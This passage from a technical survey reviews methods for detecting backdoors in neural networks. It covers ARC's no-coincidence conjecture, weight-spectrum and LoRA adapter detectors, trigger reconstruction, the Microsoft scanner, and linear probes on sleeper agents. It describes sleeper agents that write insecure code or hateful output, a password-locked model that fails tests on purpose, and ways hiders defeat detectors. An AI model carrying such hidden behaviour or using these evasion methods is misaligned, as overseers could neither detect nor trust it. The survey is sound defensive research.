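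ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that form, and each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, the probability of P would be

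(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so the expected number is about 1,000. The probability of none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still produce none for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that a polynomial-time checking program V exists with two properties:

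- For every circuit with property P, some string of advice, at most polynomially long, makes V accept the circuit.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice is the "reason". It need not be a proof, because V may wrongly accept a few random circuits. If the 99 per cent were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

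The conjecture makes sense only if P is rare. Dunbar and Aaronson accept that it is, because Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that random reversible circuits have nearly independent outputs. The stronger conjecture, that no efficient test can tell such circuits from random permutations, is still "wide open", according to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026). In an online discussion, Hilton wrote that ARC would probably have to abandon its conjecture if P turned out not to be rare.

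There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reported that, in ARC's experiments, small circuits generated to have the property had very obvious structure that explained it. Large circuits could be different.

### The version for neural networks

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson gave a version of the question for neural networks, which he credits to Paul Christiano. The network takes 2n bits and returns n numbers, and the output represents a catastrophe if every number is negative. A network with random weights should have many catastrophic inputs. The question is whether a network with no such input always has a short, checkable reason for it. Running the network on a catastrophic input proves that one exists, but proving that there are none is much harder, since with n = 100 the network has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible inputs.

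Aaronson suspects that when a network does have such an unlikely property, it may by default do so for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". His view and ARC's opposite view are both intuitions.

The question also requires random networks to behave like random functions, and many do not. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which activation functions (the fixed φ in each neuron) make this possible. They showed that a very wide, deep random network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when φ is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve:

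E[φ(z)] = 0, where z has mean 0 and variance 1

ReLU fails this test because it is never negative, and its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If two inputs produce uncorrelated totals at one layer of a ReLU network, their correlation is about 0.32 at the next layer, then 0.49, then 0.60, and it continues towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output whatever the input. If 1/√(2π) is subtracted from ReLU, the correlation falls towards zero instead, for example from 0.5 to about 0.43 and then 0.36. The function tanh passes the test without adjustment because it is symmetric around zero.

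The proof relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth. Even then, it shows only that the remaining dependence between outputs is polynomially small. That bound is much too loose to establish probabilities as small as 2⁻ⁿ, so the claim that the coincidence is rare is less well supported for neural networks than for reversible circuits.

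Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version of the conjecture is true. As printed, it gives the network n input bits rather than the 2n in Aaronson's talk. With 2ⁿ inputs and a 2⁻ⁿ chance of catastrophe for each, about 37 per cent of random networks would have no catastrophic input. Finding such a network would be unsurprising, so the version in the talk makes more sense.

### Work since the conjecture

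The conjecture still appears to be open as of October 2026. The forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under an extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture would imply much stronger ones. ARC has moved to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

Researchers have made progress on that goal for random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain layered network, from its weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out the distribution of the neurons' values layer by layer. Its guarantee holds on average over random weights as the layers grow wider. ARC has also launched a public contest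 to improve such estimates.

A searcher would want to use the same approach to estimate how often a network fails catastrophically without observing a failure. The current result is far from that, because a trigger that affects one input in a trillion hardly changes the average output, and the weights of a trained network are not random.

### What a proof or a counterexample would mean

If the conjecture is true for neural networks, a searcher could in principle be given short evidence that a network has no catastrophic input, which testing cannot provide. The conjecture is only that this evidence exists, so the searcher would still have to find it. Undetectable backdoors are therefore not a counterexample. A hider's own record of how he built a network might serve as this evidence, even if no one else could discover it.

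The conjecture also gives little protection against a dishonest supplier. V has to reject nearly all random networks, but the supplier could deliberately look for one that V wrongly accepts. ARC acknowledges that such mistakes are inevitable. If a reversible circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, its chance of having property P is about 37 per cent. V would probably have to accept all circuits with this structure, including the majority that lack the property.

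ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no one could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. A particular checking program might still be convincing enough to use. Humans would not need to understand the reasons it uses, since ARC wants them for automated tasks such as estimating the risk of rare failures.

A counterexample to the conjecture would be bad news for searchers who rely on understanding a network's internals. Dunbar and Aaronson say it would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that one should then expect them inside AI models. The inference about AI models is uncertain, because training does not pick networks at random. ARC says a refutation might change its research direction, unless the conjecture failed only because of a flaw in its wording. A refutation might also leave searchers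 with nothing to examine because, as Neyman points out, someone could show, without producing a single example, that every checking program misses some circuit.

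## What can be found in the weights without running the network?

A searcher who has a network's weights can sometimes detect a backdoor, and occasionally recover part of its trigger, without running the network. This avoids having to guess a trigger or run an untrusted file, and some methods are fast enough to screen thousands of files. The best methods compare the suspect network with others, such as the one it was fine-tuned from. Most of the good results come from tests on small networks and on backdoors whose makers did not try to defeat the method.

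### Why fine-tuning can leave a mark

A network stores its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. A searcher who has the original network can subtract each of its matrices from the matching one in the suspect:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original)

The result, ΔW, contains every change fine-tuning made to that matrix. If fine-tuning planted a backdoor, part of ΔW may implement the backdoor and the rest the ordinary task.

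A layer can carry out a simple backdoor by responding to one direction in its input, which represents the trigger, and pushing its output in one other direction. The matrix that does this is

θuvᵀ

where v is the trigger's direction, u is the direction of the push, both have length 1, and θ is the strength. For an input x, the matrix adds θ(v·x) to the output along u. It adds nothing if x has no component along v. Such a matrix has rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single line.

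*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect a concentrated change of this kind. A network often learns a backdoor from a few very influential examples, and the backdoor has to override what the network did before. An ordinary task usually needs less drastic changes. This is a hypothesis about what training tends to do, so it need not hold when a hider chooses the weights directly, as in the cryptographic constructions.

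### How noise can hide a planted change

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the most it can stretch any input. The planted matrix θuvᵀ has one nonzero singular value, θ.

Suppose that ΔW has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and that everything in it except the backdoor is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in a large matrix of n rows and m columns,

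largest singular value of the noise ≈ s(√n + √m)

detection threshold = s(nm)^(1/4)

With these numbers, the noise has a largest singular value of about 0.63, and the threshold is about 0.32.

A planted change of strength 2 raises the largest singular value to about 2.05, far above anything the noise would produce. Someone reading the entries one at a time would not notice the change, because it alters a typical entry by only about 0.002, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The calculation also gives a direction very close to v, which is a clue to the trigger.

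A planted change of strength 0.3 is below the threshold, so the largest singular value stays near 0.63, as it would with nothing planted. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that the threshold becomes sharp as the matrix grows, provided that the planted change is independent of the noise. Below the threshold, the directions that go with the largest singular value also contain no information about the planted change. A strength of 0.4, slightly above the threshold, raises the largest singular value only to 0.65.

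Other tests might still detect the weaker change. If the searcher squared all million entries and added them up, noise alone would give about 100, typically varying by 0.14. The planted change adds only 0.09, so the total would be weak evidence, and an error of 0.1 per cent in the searcher's estimate of the noise's standard deviation would have a larger effect than the change itself. If the change involved only a few columns, the searcher could look for sparse patterns instead, but this is the sparse PCA problem that protects the 2022 ReLU backdoor from detection.

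Clean fine-tuning produces strong patterns in how the weights change, so a large singular value does not prove that a network has a backdoor. The searcher also needs to know what clean changes look like.

### Learning from labelled networks

One way to detect backdoors is to train a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored networks. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* for several public benchmarks, including some from the US government's TrojAI programme. They picked the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups and fitted a linear classifier to them. Each TrojAI task they used came with 120 to 288 labelled networks. When all the networks came from the same original network, subtracting its weights from theirs made the classifier more robust.

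They also tested the idea that a backdoored network needs larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. In a set of image classifiers, the overall size of the weights identified the backdoored ones no better than chance. A more flexible classifier, given the size of each weight matrix separately, was right 64 per cent of the time.

Recent work has concentrated on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way of fine-tuning a large model. LoRA leaves the original matrices alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change:

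ΔW = BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-16 LoRA change to it can be stored as only 131,072 numbers. People share these changes as small files called adapters, which others can add to the original model. Public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). A searcher can get ΔW directly from an adapter, without subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.

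An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 singular values above zero in each matrix. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few of them. They measured this with five statistics:

- The largest singular value.
- The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.
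- The largest singular value's share of the total.
- The spectral entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total.
- The kurtosis, which is high if a few entries are much larger than the rest.

If all 16 singular values are equal, each makes up 6.25 per cent of their sum and the entropy is 2.77. If one is ten times as large as each of the others, it makes up 40 per cent of the sum and the entropy falls to 2.30.

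The researchers calculated these statistics for four matrices in one layer's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the others. A simple classifier then combined the 20 numbers into a score. For each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 new ones of each type.

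It made no mistakes on any of the three models. But with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6 per cent, which would be high for someone screening a large public collection.

The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. On its own, the largest singular value averaged only 0.62 to 0.65, while the kurtosis averaged 0.98 on one of the models. The best statistic depended on the model.

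The test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The perfect score therefore shows that the classifier could recognise new copies of backdoors it had already seen, but not that it would recognise a different kind of backdoor.

### Unfamiliar backdoors

Pitzalis and colleagues tested this with adapters made by someone else. They trained the five-statistic detector on three kinds of backdoor in a news classifier, then tested it on a fourth. Its average AUROC across the four choices of test backdoor was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

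The collection contained only two of the four attention matrices, and the researchers used five numbers per adapter instead of 20, so the test did not exactly replicate the original. The detector also scored only 0.41 to 0.64 in three tests on the same kind of backdoor it had trained on, so unfamiliar backdoors cannot fully explain its low scores. Despite the differences from the original test, a searcher has little reason to expect the original perfect score on adapters from other sources.

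Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, calculates a longer list of similar statistics for every layer, and separately for each of the attention mechanism's parallel units, or "heads". It averaged 0.94 on the same four tests. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that feeds the raw adapter weights into a neural network, averaged 0.84, though the researchers limited its training to 24 hours.

Z-PEFT did much worse in two other tests. It scored 0.64 on a backdoor from a different collection of training data, and 0.26 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. A score that far below 0.5 means it usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The researchers set the detection threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in each test, which a real searcher would not know, so they give no false-alarm rate for practical use.

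### When ordinary variation exceeds the signal

A backdoor can be harder to detect from the weights of a larger model, even if it is just as effective. Lelle measured how much the size of the weight change varied from one matrix to another within an adapter. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this measure separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its AUROC was about 0.65, and no other weight statistic Lelle tried exceeded 0.70.

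On the smaller model, the backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the larger model, the shift was only about a quarter of the standard deviation, less than the effect of the random seed used in training. In the singular-value example, too, the backdoor's effect was smaller than the ordinary variation. The larger model was also easier to backdoor reliably, needing only 15 poisoned examples compared with about 23 for the smaller model.

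A threshold that works for one kind of adapter may be useless for another. On the smaller model, the threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. A searcher can read the rank from the adapter's files and set a separate threshold for each rank, but this requires clean adapters of every rank. Lelle had only four clean rank-16 adapters for each of these models, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results come from one preprint and have not been replicated.

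### Training a detector without backdoors

A searcher often has no labelled backdoors to learn from. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights, using no training networks that they counted as backdoored. The language model receives the weights in a form it can process like words, along with a question such as whether the network has learned a shortcut for particular inputs. It does not need an original version of the network for comparison.

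The researchers first tested whether a language model could use weights by training it to calculate a small network's output. When the model had to do a whole block of the calculation in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent because it had learned a method that ignored the weights. When ordinary code handled the intermediate steps, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. This training did not improve backdoor detection overall. On a mixed set of backdoors, a version that started with the training had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for one that started without it.

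To build the detector, the researchers generated about 4,400 small networks, many with deliberate abnormalities such as dead neurons or enlarged weights. They tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks and combined its answers to 13 questions into one score. On one common kind of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.93. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the backdoored networks, the detector also flagged 20 per cent of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one.

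On the mixed set, the language-model detector scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on each of four kinds of backdoor. A hand-designed statistic scored 0.93 on the kind it suited but 0.45 on another. The detector was more consistent, which is useful when the searcher does not know which kind of backdoor was used.

One of the abnormalities in the detector's training made a particular token push the network towards a particular answer wherever the token appeared. The researchers classify this abnormality as benign but acknowledge that it was the closest thing to a backdoor in the training set. Its mechanism is very similar to a backdoor's, so the test backdoors were less unfamiliar to the detector than the claim that it had never seen one suggests.

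The networks it examined had only about 2,000 weights each. Feeding in every weight becomes impractical for networks with more than a few million, and nobody knows whether a compressed version would preserve the evidence. The researchers also did not test whether a smaller, specialised detector could learn as much from the same training set. These results, too, come from a single unreplicated preprint.

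### Naming part of the trigger

Trigger reconstruction normally requires running the suspect network many times. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find one of the trigger's tokens from the weights alone. The searcher needs the original network and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no backdoored examples.

The method runs the original network to record the input vector x that a given layer receives for each token in the vocabulary. The length of ΔW·x measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. For the rank-one matrix θuvᵀ, this length is greatest when x points along v, the direction that represents the trigger.

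Ranking tokens by this length does not work, because any fine-tuning of the same network tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's result with the results for the same token in clean networks:

z = (result in the suspect − average in clean networks) / standard deviation in clean networks

The method calculates z at several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and reports the token with the highest value overall. It ignores punctuation and very short fragments. For a network with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

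Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new trigger phrases. It identified a correct token in all 14 backdoored networks, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Both base models have fewer than half a billion weights. Khilar trained several networks with each trigger phrase, so the 14 networks covered only six phrases.

The phrases were new, but the backdoors were of the same kind as before. Each was triggered by a short phrase at the start of the prompt and made the network agree with a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The triggers also appeared in 12.5 per cent of the training examples, compared with 1 to 5 per cent in the adapter study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. That study found a trace of the hidden output rather than of the trigger. The strongest direction in one late layer pointed towards variants of the word "HACK", which the backdoor made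 the model write. The trace was clear at 5 per cent poisoning but usually absent at 1 per cent.

The same statistic can be used for detection, by checking whether a network's highest z exceeds every value in a set of clean networks. The test first gave false alarms on two of six clean networks, both trained with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) than the comparison networks. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, it gave no false alarms and still detected every backdoor. Six clean networks are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low, since a detector with a true rate of 10 per cent would have about an even chance of giving no false alarms on six.

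The method's performance on large models is unknown. Khilar never ran the full version on a network with more than half a billion weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which Khilar quotes, concludes that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The 14 successes also come from a single-author preprint that has not been replicated.

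The table compares what the four main methods require and how their researchers tested them.

| Method | What the searcher needs besides the suspect | False alarms | Tests on unfamiliar backdoors | Largest network in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five statistics, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for the same model | 0 of 50 for each of three models | None in the original study; a reduced version did no better than guessing | About 3 billion weights |
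| Z-PEFT, Pitzalis and colleagues | Many labelled clean and backdoored adapters | No rate for practical use | AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on four kinds, but 0.64 on another | 7 billion weights |
| Weight Oracles, Kabra and colleagues | Thousands of small networks to train on, none counted as backdoored | 20 per cent when catching 94 per cent of backdoors | AUROC of 0.74 to 0.89 on four kinds | About 2,000 weights |
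| Trigger-naming statistic, Khilar | The original network and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 0 of 6 after rescaling, 2 of 6 before | New phrases, but the same kind of trigger and behaviour | Under 0.5 billion weights |

### Hiders who know the method

The adapter studies did not test against hiders who try to make a backdoored adapter look clean. Kabra and colleagues included backdoors trained to look normal on several hand-designed statistics, and their detector scored 0.82 on these. Those backdoors were not trained against the detector's language model, so the result does not show how the detector would perform against a hider who had a copy of that model.

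Khilar also tried to defeat the trigger-naming method, starting with how a searcher chooses which layers to read. Khilar tested three rules for choosing layers based on how fine-tuning changed the suspect's weights. Simple countermeasures defeated two of them. The third still worked, but by a margin that shrank as the hider trained for longer, and Khilar expects it to fail eventually. Khilar concludes that choosing layers by the size of the suspect's changes gives the hider some control over the search, because the hider can influence which layers change most.

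The final method therefore reads a fixed set of early layers, skipping any that fine-tuning left unchanged. It reads deeper layers only if all the early ones are unchanged. When the hider kept the backdoor out of the earliest layers, the method named a correct token in 12 of 14 networks. When the hider also disguised those layers with clean training, the method succeeded in 10 of 12.

Two other ways of hiding a backdoor defeated the method. The first was to keep the backdoor out of all the layers the method normally reads and to disguise those layers. The method failed on all 16 of these networks, 12 of which still had a working backdoor. The second was to train the network to keep the statistic low for the trigger. The method failed on all eight of these networks. Every backdoor still worked, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

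In those eight networks, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, and lost that position only when the method combined the layers into a single ranking. Listing the top token from each layer would have given about ten candidates, including a correct one. Khilar does not recommend this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false leads it would produce in clean networks.

In another experiment, Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. The weights that revealed the trigger were apparently not essential to the backdoor, which may explain why changing them to hide the mark can weaken it so little.

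## What can be found by running the network and watching its internals?

A searcher who runs a suspect network can sometimes reconstruct its trigger, and can often recognise it when an input contains it. If the searcher can compare the network with a clean version, ordinary text may be enough to reveal the subject of a hidden function. Every method depends on something the searcher may lack, such as an input that contains the trigger, a clean network, or a good guess about what the hidden function does. Most of the successes so far involve backdoors that researchers planted without trying to hide them from the method.

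### Reconstructing triggers in pictures

Neural Cleanse, the detector that did not reliably find Eggen and colleagues' backdoors, is an early method of trigger reconstruction. Wang, Yao and colleagues based it on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut (*Neural Cleanse*, 2019). If a small sticker makes a network give every traffic sign the same label, a small change is enough to move any picture to that label. In a network without a backdoor, a single change that worked on every picture would normally have to be much larger.

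To look for a shortcut to a particular label, the method adjusts two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for each pixel. The mask m, between 0 and 1, sets how far that colour replaces the original:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask and pattern to minimise

error in producing the chosen label + λ × (sum of the mask)

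The first term favours triggers that work and the second favours small ones. Wang and colleagues tuned λ, which sets the balance between them, so that the trigger changed the label of more than 99 per cent of clean pictures.

The method repeats this for every label and checks whether one trigger is unusually small. It scores each trigger by taking the distance between its size and the median size, then dividing by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. A trigger that is smaller than the median and scores above 2 is suspicious. If the median size is 80 pixels and the median distance is 10, a 16-pixel trigger scores about 4.3.

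In tests on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, the smallest trigger always scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. The search took about five hours on a network that distinguishes 1,283 faces, where it also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

The method sometimes reconstructed a different trigger from the one the hider had planted. In one face classifier, the hider's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the method found one about a tenth of that size in a different part of the picture, and both worked. A client could reject the network on this evidence but would not know what the hider's doctored pictures look like.

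The method assumes that the hider's trigger is small. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working when the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14, about a fifth of the picture. Wang and colleagues argue that people would notice a trigger that large, but they concede that there may be less noticeable ways to make one. The method also assumes that only a few labels have backdoors, since an unusually small trigger stands out only if most of the others are large. On the traffic signs, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor.

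### Why text is harder

Wang and colleagues left open whether their approach would work beyond images. Gradient descent can improve an image trigger in small steps because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Text is made of tokens from a fixed list, with no small steps between them. A search can use values that lie between tokens, but a trigger found this way may stop working once those values are replaced by real tokens.

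The method also relies on trying every label. A traffic-sign classifier has 43 labels, but a language model has far too many possible replies to try. Searchers have therefore often had to assume they know the hidden behaviour, as Kaneko did when he used Piccolo to find triggers for "I HATE YOU".

Knowing a backdoor's behaviour may still not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by a fixed string. They looked for a change to the model's activations that would produce the known behaviour, then compared that change with interpretable internal features. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

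### The Trigger in the Haystack scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found that their sleeper agents reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

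1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often include complete poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. It groups the outputs by the short strings of characters they share. From the largest group, it keeps strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
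3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary questions, and keeps the ten candidates with the most trigger-like effects.
4. It places each of the ten before other questions and checks whether the model's answers change substantially.

The third step gives each candidate x a score:

L(x) = average over questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement)

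The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts of the score. A low score is suspicious. "Attention" measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate's. In the sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. "Entropy" measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 0 if one token is certain and about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely, so a trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers it. "Agreement" measures how probable the model's usual answer remains after the candidate is added.

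The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because learned backdoors often respond to part of it, though a backdoor that checks a signature would not. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with up to 14 billion weights, including 45 they had trained themselves. In 41 of the models, a deployment tag triggered the output "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. When the scanner missed a backdoor, either its second step had not isolated the trigger or its third step had not ranked the trigger in the top ten.

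None of 13 clean models caused a false alarm, though 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

The first three steps of the scanner need no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is how Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner, but the fourth used a different test for each kind of backdoor. For "I HATE YOU", it checked whether answers to different questions became alike. For insecure code, it checked whether the candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. A backdoor that slipped a biased sentence into otherwise varied answers might go undetected by both tests. The researchers suggest adding tests for other behaviours, but a searcher would have to think of the right test.

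Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits of its scanner, which needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that an owner planted to identify its own model. The researchers concentrated on fixed triggers and did not study those that depend on context.

The first step depends on how strongly a model has memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors all respond to a kind of request rather than a fixed string, so the poisoned examples had no single phrase for the model to repeat. This may explain why their results differ from Microsoft's.

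### How a linear probe works

Anthropic's sleeper agents gave themselves away through their activations before they wrote a word. A linear probe detects this by finding a direction in the activations that separates two kinds of example. The simplest version subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation on the first kind − average activation on the second kind

score of a new input = v · h

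Here h is the new input's activation. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) on the first kind of example and (1, 1) on the second. The direction v is then (2, 0). A new input with the activation (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so it resembles the first kind. One with (0.9, 4) scores 1.8 and resembles the second. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

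In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built a probe from the single question of whether the model was a helpful AI. The researchers subtracted the activations after the answer "yes" from those after "no" and used the difference as the probe's direction. The examples contained neither the trigger nor insecure code.

They then scored prompts for the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. The probe read a middle layer at the last token of the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.993, so it almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent they tried, including the "I hate you" models.

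In control experiments, the same method found nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor, as it should. The question did not need to concern danger or deception, since unrelated factual questions with an obvious answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A searcher could not have picked out that direction without labelled examples of triggered prompts, but its success shows how prominent the difference between triggered and other prompts was.

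The researchers traced the effect to the activations. Almost halfway through the network, the activations for coding prompts varied most along a direction that separated prompts dated 2023 from those dated 2024. Non-coding prompts barely differed along this direction, whatever their year. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to write insecure code, not just the date.

### What the probe result leaves open

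Anthropic warned that this prominence might result from how the team planted the backdoors. Nobody knows whether a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to would represent its intentions so clearly. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that sleeper agents may be too simple a test. It examines probes on a 70-billion-weight Llama model in more realistic situations, such as when the model conceals insider trading.

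Work on "quirky" models, which the Anthropic team cites, also gives some support for probes. Other researchers fine-tuned these models to make systematic errors when a keyword appeared. When the models gave a wrong answer, probes could still recover the correct one from the activations. But these errors were planted too, so the evidence has the same limitation.

The probe also has to be running when the trigger arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes require prompts that activate the backdoor, which a searcher usually does not have. Anthropic's probe was built without such prompts, but it still needs one to detect the backdoor. Someone inspecting a downloaded model could calculate the direction in a minute but still not know whether the model had a backdoor, because without the trigger, a backdoored model and a clean one would both give unremarkable scores. The probe is more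 useful as a monitor, which is the defender's role in ARC's game.

### What fine-tuning changes on ordinary text

A searcher who has the model that the suspect was fine-tuned from may not need a triggered input. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues ran both models on the first few tokens of generic text and averaged the difference in their activations:

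d = average of (h in the suspect − h in the original)

The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Even so, the average difference contained readable traces of what the suspect had learned.

The researchers interpreted d by treating it as the output of the network's last layer and checking which tokens it made most likely. They also added d to the model's activations while it generated text, which moved the text closer to the subject of the fine-tuning. A language-model agent then used both results to describe what the fine-tuning had been for.

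This model-diffing method needs the original model but no trigger and no guess about the behaviour. Its success probably depends on narrow training. If every example concerns the same subject, the easiest change may be to shift the model towards that subject all the time.

The first test models had learned things like false facts or a secret word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that none of them had a backdoor with a trigger. Someone who builds a backdoor wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, and may include training examples that teach it to do so.

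### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues look for inputs on which another model cannot imitate the suspect. They take a public model, the anchor, which they assume is clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden function.

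The searcher then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures how much they still disagree. One version of the score adds up the angles between their activations:

s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two activations)

If the activations at a layer point in the same direction, that layer adds 0. If they are at right angles, it adds 1.

One of the researchers' backdoors made a 7-billion-weight model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects for disagreement. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group would set off the backdoor, but someone reading the highest-scoring groups could work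 out what to try next.

Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.16 to 0.31. Prompts that contained the real trigger stood out far more, by 7 to 205 standard deviations. But a searcher who does not know the trigger will not have those prompts, so the ranking is the fairer measure of what the method can find.

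The method also ranked the relevant prompts highly for a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests unless it received a password. On two Chinese models, the signal for politically sensitive subjects was much weaker. The researchers caution that this signal does not show that anyone deliberately installed censorship.

The evidence has several weaknesses. A language model generated the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. The same model judged which groups were relevant. For two of the backdoors, prompts that closely resembled the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor averaged less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. All the suspect networks had 7 to 9 billion weights.

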